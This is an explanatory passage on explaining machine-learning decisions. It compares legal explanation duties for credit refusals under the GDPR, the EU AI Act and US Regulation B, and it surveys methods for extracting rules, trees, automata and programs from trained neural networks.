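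The judges didn't discuss surrogate models, but the words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness as well as fidelity. A lender that explains a neural network with a rule that merely agrees with it in most cases may be describing principles it never applied.

### Counterfactual explanations

The suggestion about different data resembles an earlier proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to someone's data that would have produced the result she wanted. The paper recommended such explanations because controllers could give them without disclosing a model, although Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

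Let *f* be the model, *x* the applicant's data and *y*′ the desired output. The method looks for altered data *x*′ that minimise

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *d* measures how far the altered data are from the real ones. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the desired output, and the method raises it until the altered data come close enough to that output.

In the loan example, the applicant with the faulty default record would have been approved without the default, or with a guarantor. Each alternative changes one fact, so they are equally close if *d* counts changes. A lender that mentions only the guarantor tells her the truth but gives her no reason to check her record. The lender could reasonably exclude past defaults from the search because she can't change her past, but its explanation would then never mention the faulty default.

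Several counterfactuals together would solve this problem in the loan example. But when a model has hundreds of inputs, there may be far too many counterfactuals to list, and the lender chooses which ones the applicant sees.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision is certain only where software decides alone. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation if they consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer (the organisation using the system) must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including creditworthiness assessment, but only where other EU law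 does not already provide it.

Articles 13 and 14 serve the people who operate the system. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person oversee the system, recognise when she is relying on it too much, and override it. Neither article gives an applicant anything directly, but as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, deployers need the provider's information to give their own explanations.

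In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to credit scoring and the other Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses subject to the 2027 date.

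Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. On paper, an applicant can rely on Article 86 in December 2026, while the lender can't yet demand the matching information from its provider under Article 13.

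It is uncertain whether the applicant would succeed. The postponed provisions include Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system, so a lender could argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. Neither the recital that justifies the new dates nor the amended timetable mentions Article 86.

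The amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start, unless the design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. As worded, the exemption covers the whole Act, not just the postponed sections, so a private lender that keeps its old scoring model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

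The applicant would still have her rights under the GDPR, which the Omnibus did not change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a separate bill. Under that bill, a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires less explanation of how the model works. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has thirty days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The lender must either state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. These rules apply whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

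The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one way to choose the principal reasons from a scoring system. One method compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Under the loan unit, the lowest passing sum is 2.0, from an adequate income (0.9) and a clean record (1.1). The refused applicant matches these people on income but falls 1.1 short on her record, so the default is the only reason.

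Another accepted method compares her with the average applicant. If all eight combinations of facts are equally common, the average contributions are 0.45 for income, 0.55 for a clean record and 1.15 for a guarantor. She falls short of the average by 1.15 on the guarantor and 0.55 on her record, so the missing guarantor becomes the main reason. If the lender gave only one reason, she would not hear about the default.

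The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders need to be able to validate them. In a 2023 circular, the bureau added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that isn't the real one.

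Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the 67 documents the bureau withdrew. The National Consumer Law Center notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the bureau did not question the content or conclusions of any of these documents in its withdrawal notice. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* adds that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

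Withdrawing the guidance doesn't change the statute or Regulation B, so lenders that use opaque models must still give specific reasons. They no longer have the bureau's explicit warning about approximate explanations.

### One refusal under each standard

The table compares four things the lender might send the applicant if the loan unit refuses her without human involvement and Article 86 covers the refusal. The entries are inferences from the legal texts, not rulings.

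| What she receives | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule, applied to her facts | Probably enough | Probably enough, if the lender also states the unit's role | Enough if it identifies the default as a reason |
| A counterfactual about the default | Possibly enough, if she also learns which data the lender used | Possibly enough, if the lender also states the unit's role | Enough only if it also states the default as a reason |
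| The list of weights | Probably not enough | Probably not enough | Not enough |
| The source code | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |

A patient applicant could work out the answer herself from three weights and a threshold, and the judges ruled out only *complex* formulas. But the weights could mislead her if the lender used the version of the unit with mixed inputs. Source code is more useful to a court or a data protection authority for checking whether the lender's explanation is true.

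The surrogate "approve if there is a guarantor" could fail under the GDPR even though the exact rule passes, because it isn't the procedure the lender applied. A US notice that gave "no guarantor" as the principal reason might still be acceptable under the method that compares the applicant with average applicants.

A lender can calculate counterfactuals and principal reasons from the model itself without extracting a rule, so Stan and colleagues go too far in calling symbolic methods "uniquely well-suited" to legal demands for transparency. A rule does have a narrower advantage under the GDPR, because it states the principles behind the result, and the applicant is entitled to those principles.

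## The case for summarising a trained model in rules and trees

Supporters of rule extraction think a lender that has to state the principles behind its refusals can keep its neural network and extract rules or a decision tree that behave in nearly the same way. Replacing the network with a short list of rules instead might lead to worse lending decisions. Staff can compare the extracted rules or tree with what they know about lending, trace the reason for a refusal, and notice if a postcode counts for more than it should.

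The lender could also train a tree directly on its past loans. Supporters of extraction expect a tree taken from the network to be better, partly because the lender has a limited number of past loans, while the network can label as many invented applicants as the algorithm needs. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) add in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* that a properly trained opaque model has "smoothed out" irregularities in the data, so it may reflect the underlying pattern better than the records do.

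Some people go further and let the extracted tree make the decisions. Its accuracy then matters more than its fidelity to the network, whereas a tree meant to explain the network has to reproduce the network's mistakes too.

### How much of the network a method uses

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed the standard classification of extraction methods in 1995. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) describe it in their review, *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. The best-known part of the classification sorts methods by how much they use the network's internal workings.

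Pedagogical methods use only a network's inputs and outputs. For the loan unit, such a method would run all eight combinations of facts and look for a formula that fits the results. Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit, then merge them. For the loan unit, they would start from its weights and threshold. Eclectic methods use the network's interior to help find rules that link inputs directly to outputs. With a larger loan model, an eclectic method might use the weights to discard inputs that hardly matter, then vary only the rest.

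Pedagogical methods work on any model, including one that a lender rents and can't inspect, but they can only establish fidelity. Decompositional methods come closer to faithfulness, but they need access to the weights and often assume a particular kind of network.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 81 distinct methods in 89 papers, the earliest from 1988. Seventy-eight of the methods describe a whole network, and three explain single decisions. Most were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers.

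### TREPAN and the network as oracle

Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical method, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN first runs the trained network on its training examples and replaces the real outcomes with the network's outputs. The network then serves as an "oracle" that labels any further cases.

Ordinary tree-learning programs, such as C4.5, divide the training examples at every split, so the tests near the bottom of the tree may depend on only a few. TREPAN generates more examples when it needs them. Suppose its tree for the loan unit has already split on whether an applicant has a guarantor, and the next step is to choose a test for those without one. TREPAN creates applicants without a guarantor, draws their other values at random according to how common each value is in the training data, and runs the network on them. In Craven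 and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each split.

TREPAN draws each value separately, so some of these applicants will be implausible, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment. Some of the tree's tests may then describe only how the network treats such unrealistic cases.

A TREPAN split can be an m-of-n test, which is true when at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. The search starts with the single condition that best separates the outputs. It then tries adding another condition, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one. Among applicants without a guarantor, it might start with "adequate income" and add "no past default". If *m* stays at 1, applicants pass by meeting either condition; if it rises to 2, they must meet both. The stricter test separates approvals from refusals perfectly, so TREPAN would choose it.

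To decide which part of the tree to extend next, TREPAN calculates for each unfinished node *n*

*f*(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that 40% of cases reach with 95% fidelity scores 0.02. One that only 10% of cases reach, with 60% fidelity, scores 0.04, so TREPAN extends it first.

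Trepan stops extending a branch when nearly all the cases there are very likely to get the same output. If *p* is the share of cases with the most common output, the probability that *p* < 1 − ε must be below δ. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. They also limited each tree to 15 tests, because matching the network very closely might take a very large tree.

They compared TREPAN with C4.5, which learned from the original data, on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of Congress by their votes. All figures in the table except the tree sizes come from examples the programs had not seen in training.

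| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Average number of tests, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Average number of tests, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |

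TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On heart disease, they closed most of the accuracy gap between C4.5 and the network. The tree sizes somewhat understate the complexity of TREPAN's trees, because one m-of-n test can contain many conditions. Its protein-coding trees had 36 conditions against 155 in C4.5's, but its promoter trees had about 24 against 11.

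These results support extraction as a way of getting a better tree. The trees did less well as explanations of the networks on promoters, where they disagreed with the network on one example in seven. The networks were also small, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

Johansson and colleagues later ran a broader test on 25 data sets. They trained ordinary decision trees on the networks' outputs for the original training examples, without generating new ones. Fidelity on unseen cases averaged 88.3%, ranging from 71.5% on sonar signals to 98.1% on a small medical data set. The largest trees came from a set of 1,000 German borrowers and agreed with the network on 82.3% of cases. If a lender used such a tree to explain the network's decisions, the tree would give a different decision for about one in six applicants. On those data the network was also barely more accurate than the tree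 (64.9% against 64.7%), which removes the main reason for keeping the network.

### Reading rules from the weights

The simplest decompositional method looks for every set of inputs that is enough to activate a unit whatever the other inputs are. Towell and Shavlik (1993) call this approach SUBSET in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. On the loan unit, it starts with single inputs and finds that only the guarantor's weight of 2.3 reaches the threshold of 1.8. It then tries pairs and finds that an adequate income and a clean record together reach 2.0. All the other sufficient sets contain one of these two sets, so SUBSET discards them as redundant. It ends with the correct formula, "(income AND no default) OR guarantor".

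A unit with *n* yes/no inputs has 2ⁿ input combinations to check. One of Towell and Shavlik's networks has 228 inputs, which would give about 4 × 10⁶⁸ combinations. Even if the search were instant, the resulting list of rules could be just as unmanageable. If a unit has 20 equally weighted inputs and activates when any ten are present, writing a separate rule for each combination of ten takes 184,756 rules.

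Practical versions therefore limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions in each rule extracted from a diagnostic network and still got over 400 rules for one of its 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik's version of SUBSET produced 322 rules for recognising promoters.

Their alternative, MofN, treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. For the loan unit, it works as follows:

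1. Group similar weights. The algorithm merges the closest groups until none are less than 0.25 apart. Income (0.9) and a clean record (1.1) are 0.2 apart, so they form one group, and the guarantor (2.3) stays alone.
2. Average each group. Income and a clean record now both have a weight of 1.0.
3. Drop groups that never affect the output. Both groups matter here, so both remain.
4. Refit the threshold with the weights fixed. The old threshold of 1.8 still gives the right output in all eight cases, so it can stay.
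5. Write a weighted rule. The unit approves when the number of facts that hold in the first group, plus 2.3 if there is a guarantor, reaches 1.8.
6. Simplify it. The unit approves if 2 of {adequate income, no past default} hold, or if there is a guarantor.

Dropping groups of inputs simplifies a larger unit more. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* gives the example of a unit with a threshold of 10.9, three inputs (A, C and F) with weights of about 6.1, and four with weights of about 1.1. Any two of the large weights exceed the threshold, but one large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5. The small ones therefore never change the result, and the unit reduces to "2 of {A, C, F}".

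Averaging can also introduce errors. If the loan unit's threshold were 1.0, a clean record (1.1) would be enough for approval but an adequate income (0.9) would not. Averaging makes both weights 1.0, so no threshold can separate them, and the extracted rule gets at least one of the eight cases wrong.

The version of the loan unit with mixed inputs causes a different problem. When the method is extended to cover counts, it groups the two larger weights (1.25 and 1.05), drops the small negative one, and produces the rule "approve if the second and third numbers add up to at least 2". The rule is correct in every case, but an applicant who doesn't know what the numbers stand for learns almost nothing from it.

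Towell and Shavlik avoided this problem by building their networks from rules that biologists had already written. Each hidden unit therefore had a name before training began, and the method assumes that training doesn't change the unit's meaning much. They acknowledge that MofN needs networks of this kind. Hidden units in most networks don't have names before training.

Within that limit, the method worked well. Its rules were about as accurate on new examples as the networks, and it produced far fewer of them than SUBSET did. The extracted rules also showed that the promoter network had learned to ignore a whole group of the biologists' original rules, those about the twist of the DNA molecule. A separate program that revised the biologists' rules directly had dropped the same group, so the finding probably reflected the data rather than the extraction method.

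For the second problem, finding the boundaries of the DNA segments that cells cut out before making a protein, MofN's rules matched the network on 93% of the training examples. But they agreed with 95% of the network's correct outputs and only 31% of its incorrect ones. The lower figure is imprecise because there were few incorrect outputs, but the gap is large. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes small weights that the network has fitted to chance patterns in its training data. This makes the rules better predictors but poor evidence about the network's mistakes, which are what an engineer or a wrongly refused applicant most needs to find.

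### Rules for a single decision

A rule can explain one decision without describing how the model treats every case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed such rules in *Anchors*. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case meets. The model almost always gives the same output for other cases that meet them, whatever their remaining values are.

For a model *f*, a case *x* and a rule *A* that *x* satisfies, the rule's precision is the probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) when *z* is a randomly altered case that also satisfies *A*. The rule's coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy *A*. The algorithm searches for the rule with the widest coverage whose precision is at least a chosen level, such as 95%. It builds rules one condition at a time, keeps several promising candidates at each step, and runs the model on more altered cases when its precision estimates are too uncertain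 to rank the candidates. Because it estimates precision from samples, it can guarantee the chosen level only with high probability.

For the applicant with an adequate income, a past default and no guarantor, the first candidate rule might be "no guarantor". If all eight combinations of these three features are equally common, the rule's precision is only 75%, because three of the four combinations without a guarantor lead to refusal. The rule "past default and no guarantor" has 100% precision and covers a quarter of cases, and from this anchor she can see that the default mattered.

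But the result depends on which altered cases the algorithm draws. Suppose only 2% of applicants without a guarantor have both an adequate income and a clean record. Then "no guarantor" has 98% precision and wider coverage, so it becomes the anchor and the default disappears from her explanation, even though the loan unit hasn't changed.

The Alan Turing Institute's guide to Anchors lists further limits. The method requires dividing continuous inputs, such as income, into bands, which can create arbitrary cut-offs. It also takes a lot of sampling, and it may find no suitable rule when the required precision is high or the model is complicated.

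LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues presented in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), also finds the conditions that would reverse a decision. Its genetic algorithm repeatedly alters and recombines copies of the applicant's data and keeps those closest to the original. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that closeness combines the number of categorical inputs that differ, such as type of job, with the distance between numerical inputs. The algorithm is meant to produce a balanced set of these close copies, some with the applicant's output and some with the opposite one.

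LORE then trains a decision tree on these neighbours. The path that the applicant follows through the tree becomes the rule for her decision, and the paths that lead to the other output with the fewest changes become counterfactual rules. For the refused applicant, the rule could be "refuse if there is a past default and no guarantor". The counterfactual rules "approve if there is a guarantor" and "approve if income is adequate and there is no past default" would show her two possible remedies.

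Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's method returns a single altered version of an applicant, whereas a counterfactual rule covers a range, such as every income above a certain level. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), by LORE's developers, argues that such rules are easier to follow than LIME's lists of weights. Ribeiro and colleagues found some support for this in a user study, where people shown anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people shown linear explanations.

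Local rules are easier to keep short, but a lender that gives each applicant a separate rule has not stated a general policy. Because LORE trains a new tree for each applicant, two applicants with similar records could receive inconsistent rules.

### What happens in deep networks

A decompositional method for a deep network has to connect rules across layers. DeepRED starts with decision trees that predict the output from the last hidden layer. It then uses the layer before to learn rules for when each condition in those trees holds, and works backwards until the rules refer only to the model's inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) explain in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* why this process becomes unmanageable.

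If a rule has three conditions on hidden units and each can be met in five ways, DeepRED replaces it with 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 rules, because it must combine every way of meeting one condition with every way of meeting the others. If each of those rules also has three conditions that can be met in five ways, DeepRED produces 125 × 125 = 15,625 rules at the next layer back. REM-D, an improved version of DeepRED, uses better trees and less memory, but its number of rules still grows exponentially.

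Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' method, ECLAIRE, avoids the multiplication by training one tree to predict, directly from the model's inputs, whether all three conditions hold together. If five paths in that tree lead to "yes", five rules replace the original one. ECLAIRE repeats this for every hidden layer and pools the results, so an extra layer adds rules but doesn't multiply them. When ECLAIRE uses the tree-learning program C5.0, its running time grows at most in proportion to *dN*³*m*, where *d* is the number of hidden layers, *N* the number of training examples and *m* the largest number of values in any layer. Doubling the number of examples can therefore multiply the running time by eight.

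In tests on six tasks, including breast cancer prognosis and particle detection, ECLAIRE produced smaller, more accurate rule sets than DeepRED and REM-D and used far less computing time and memory. The results are for the best rule set from a range of settings for each task, so someone who can't try many settings may get a worse rule set.

ECLAIRE's speed also comes at the expense of explanation. Its final rules mention only the model's inputs, so they don't show how one layer leads to the next, even though the algorithm used every layer to find them. A majority vote among the rules decides the output, so a refused applicant who meets the conditions of one "refuse" rule can't be sure that this rule explains the result until someone counts the others.

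Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tested how well rules can describe each layer separately in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*. Their networks classified images. For each hidden unit they looked for an m-of-n rule, based on the units that feed into it, that minimised

*L*(*R*) = *E*(*R*) + β*C*(*R*).

*E* is the share of cases in which rule *R* gives the wrong state for the unit, *C* measures the rule's complexity from 0 to 1, and the weight β sets how much complexity counts against a rule. The number of conditions needed to write an *m*-of-*n* rule out as separate combinations is *m* times the number of ways to choose *m* conditions from *n*. This count is 6,435 for a 5-of-13 rule, 12 for a 3-of-4 rule and 1 for a rule with one condition. *C* is the logarithm of the count, divided by the largest value that logarithm can take.

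These three rules came from one unit in a network that classified pictures of clothing. The 3-of-4 rule made about 1.7 times as many errors as the 5-of-13 rule, and the single condition made about five times as many. The 3-of-4 rule lost a modest amount of fidelity but was simple enough for a person to understand at a glance, while the single condition lost much more fidelity.

Other layers were harder to describe. In networks that recognised handwritten digits, Odense and d'Avila Garcez found the third layer the least explainable of the first three. They think many of its inputs individually have too little influence to be included in a rule but together often change the result. They concluded that it may be impossible to use rule extraction as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, but acknowledged that a more thorough search might find better rules.

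The output layer was much easier. For handwritten digits, a small penalty for complexity cut the average score from 0.7 to 0.06, while agreement with the network fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%. For photographs of faces, rules with a score of 0.024 agreed with the network 99.9% of the time. This pattern may not hold for every network. The paper's detailed results report that no rule, however complex, was accurate for the output layer of one digit network whose earlier layers were trained without labels.

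Rules for an output layer refer to hidden units, so a typical one might be "the image is a 7 if at least two of units 14, 52 and 90 are active". This rule is short and accurate, but, as with the mixed loan unit, someone still has to find out what the units respond to. Chaining it to rules for the earlier layers would bring back the errors of those rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez avoided this by giving each layer's rules the network's actual values as inputs.

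El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that pedagogical surrogates suit deep networks best, since these surrogates need only a set of inputs and the model's outputs. The researchers doubt the decompositional assumption that each hidden unit behaves like a yes/no variable with its own meaning, because networks learn distributed representations.

Large language models make both approaches harder. Johansson and colleagues extracted a tree from a network with five hidden layers and 91,456 adjustable numbers, while a large language model has billions. A language model also has no short list of named inputs, such as income and past defaults, from which to build conditions. Some researchers instead look for rules that describe single neurons or attention heads (the components that move information between words), but these rules cover parts of the computation rather than the model's overall behaviour.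 These difficulties may explain why research on extraction has levelled off since 2020, a trend reported by Stan and colleagues.

### Too many rules to read

Even a perfectly accurate set of several hundred rules may be useless to the people who asked for an explanation. Defenders of extraction can answer that nobody has to read the whole set to understand one decision. This is a reasonable answer for an applicant who wants to know why she was refused a loan, because a balanced tree with 75 endpoints can explain her refusal with only six or seven tests. An auditor checking whether the lender ever uses postcodes unfairly has to examine every branch, although a computer can search the branches for "postcode" far more easily than it can search a network's weights.

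Rules can also be written in a more compact form. A rule that requires "at least 10 of these 20 conditions" replaces 184,756 separate combinations. But a reader may find a 5-of-13 rule harder to use than several ordinary ones. Most extraction papers measure comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions, which can't show which form is easier to use.

The lender can also limit the size of the tree, as Craven and Shavlik did, or remove rules afterwards. El Mekkaoui and colleagues complain that researchers pay too little attention to removing redundant rules, which doesn't reduce fidelity. Removing any other rules makes the summary less accurate, and the lender can't tell from an average fidelity figure which applicants the summary now misdescribes.

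Johansson and colleagues propose giving each leaf of the tree its own fidelity estimate. They set aside some examples when training the network and the tree, then use them to calculate a range for how often the two agree at that leaf. Across their 25 data sets, the trees' uncorrected fidelity estimates were too high by an average of six percentage points. The correction reduced the average difference to less than one point.

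They demonstrated the method on a network that predicts whether a molecule will block an enzyme that helps the body process drugs. Under one rule, molecules with a low value on a measure of how they dissolve will not block the enzyme, with an estimated fidelity between 96% and 100%. For another group of molecules, the estimated fidelity is only 45% to 66%, and the tree's prediction is labelled "indecisive". A chemist can therefore use the first rule to check whether the network's behaviour is sensible, and ignore the tree where it shows no clear pattern.

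If all eight combinations were equally common, the estimates for the loan surrogate "approve if there is a guarantor" would be close to 100% for applicants with a guarantor and 75% for those without. The refused applicant could see from this that the surrogate is unreliable for people like her. But Johansson and colleagues go too far when they claim that users would know how well the tree approximates the model "for every instance", because each estimate is an average over everyone who reaches the same ending. The applicant also couldn't learn from the estimate that the surrogate has left out her default.

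## Automata, programs and formulas extracted from trained models

An if-then rule needs a fixed list of named inputs, such as income and past defaults, and many opaque models don't have such a list. A model that reads a borrower's payment history month by month may get six entries or sixty, and it may react to a pattern, such as two missed payments in a row, wherever it falls. Ordinary rules would need a separate condition for every pair of consecutive months. A model that plays a game affects its own next input, so a summary that is right 95% of the time can still lose the game if the other 5% of moments decide it. Physical laws relate quantities by arithmetic, which rules can only approximate with many thresholds.

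Researchers describe trained models in several symbolic forms: automata for models that read sequences, trees or programs for models that act or calculate, and formulas for models of physical systems.

### Automata for models that read sequences

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its state, an array of numbers that carries information from earlier symbols. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol. It accepts a sequence if it is in a state marked "accept" after the last symbol.

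*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) obtained automata from trained networks with L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query submits one sequence, which the teacher accepts or rejects. An equivalence query submits a whole automaton, and the teacher either approves it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton gets wrong. Here the trained network is the teacher, much as it is the oracle in TREPAN.

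Suppose a lender's network reads payment histories written with P for a paid month and M for a missed one, and rejects any history with two misses in a row. L\* first tests the empty history, P and M. The network accepts all three, so L\* builds a one-state automaton that accepts everything. MM is a counterexample, because the network rejects it. The network accepts both the empty history and M, but one more missed payment leads to rejection only after M, so the automaton needs a separate state for each. L\* now records two answers for each history: whether the network accepts it, and whether the network still accepts it with an M added.

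| History | Network's output | Output after one more missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept |
| P | accept | accept |
| M | accept | reject |
| MP | accept | accept |
| MM | reject | reject |
| MMP | reject | reject |
| MMM | reject | reject |

The table contains three different pairs of answers, so the next automaton has three states: no miss in the latest month, one miss in the latest month, and two misses in a row at some point. From the second state, P leads back to the first and M leads to the third, which the automaton never leaves. This automaton is correct for histories of any length, and L\* built it from histories of at most four months.

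Membership queries only require running the network on one sequence, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many sequences to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer to an equivalence query by comparing the L\* automaton with a second, rougher one. They build the rougher automaton by dividing the network's possible states into regions and treating each region as a single state. When the two automata disagree about a sequence, the researchers run the network on it to see which is wrong. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the sequence becomes a counterexample. If the rougher one is wrong, they split one of its regions. The process stops when the two automata agree or time runs out, but agreement does not prove that either of them matches the network.

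The method recovered the correct automaton for seven small benchmark languages in under two seconds each. It also recovered the exact language for 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages. An older technique, which divides the range of every number in the network's state into equal intervals, often produced automata with more than 60,000 states for networks that an automaton with about ten states could describe.

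The method's most useful result was exposing an error in a network for which it never found a good automaton. Weiss and colleagues had trained the network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the search for counterexamples showed that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no such error. The best automaton the method proposed in that time had 134 states and predicted the network's answers little better than chance. Each state reflects a difference in how the network treated actual inputs, so a large automaton suggests that the network has learned something complicated, in this case something other than the rule for email addresses.

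A finite automaton cannot check that brackets balance at any depth, because that requires counting without an upper bound. For networks trained on balanced brackets, L\* produced a series of candidate automata, each correct to one more level of nesting than the last.

### Decision trees that play games

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The resulting policy gives an action for every situation. A decision tree trained to imitate a neural network's policy may do badly if it learns only from situations in the network's own games, because the tree's first mistake can lead to a situation the network never reached.

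The remedy in an existing method called DAGGER is to let the tree play, record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, add these records to the training data and train a new tree. VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also takes into account how much each mistake would cost. Let *V*(*s*) be the total future reward the network can expect from situation *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the total if it takes action *a* first. VIPER selects training examples in proportion to

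*V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where the minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the cost of the worst possible action. In Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball, a wrong move costs almost nothing while the ball is far away and may cost a point when it is about to pass the paddle. The tree therefore learns mostly from the moments when its choice matters.

On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER's tree matched the network's perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes, while DAGGER needed 7,967. The tree took a few numbers as input, such as the ball's position and speed, while the network used screen images. On a harder task, making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

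Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees because software can prove properties of them. In a simplified Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent, their 31-node tree played all 50 test games to the 250-step limit. They wrote the tree and the ball's movement as linear inequalities and used a solver to check whether every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from the new position, so the proof covers games of any length.

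The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed this, and so did lengthening the paddle slightly. After either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

This proof applies only to the repaired tree. The original network did not make that mistake, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it made others. An operator who wants the guarantee has to use the tree to play instead of the network. For a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, the proof was weaker because it covered only the first ten steps and used a simplified version of the physics.

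A decision tree that software can check may still be unreadable to people. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace the tests behind one action in a VIPER tree, but people can't carry out a deep tree's computations themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

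Short programs are the main alternative, but their readability has come with a greater loss of performance. According to Bastani and colleagues, early programmatic policies by Verma and others scored below neural networks even on the pole-balancing task. Later methods can learn explainable policies without imitating a network, but many need carefully designed building blocks.

### Programs from recurrent networks

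L\* treats a network as a teacher and never has to interpret its numbers. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, instead convert the numbers themselves into variables in a Python program. Their method, MIPS, works in four steps:

1. Train recurrent networks of different sizes and keep the smallest that makes no errors in testing.
2. Simplify its weights with transformations meant to leave its behaviour unchanged.
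3. Look for clusters in its states and label them with whole numbers or bits (0 or 1).
4. Find short formulas that give the next label and the output, and put them in a loop.

For the third step, suppose one number in the state only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the network has probably been storing a whole number in scaled and shifted form.

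A network that added binary numbers had states in four tight clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. One bit was the current digit of the sum and the other was the carry. The extracted program sets the carry to 1 when at least two of the old carry and the two incoming digits are 1, as in ordinary column addition. Michaud and colleagues used verification software to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly.

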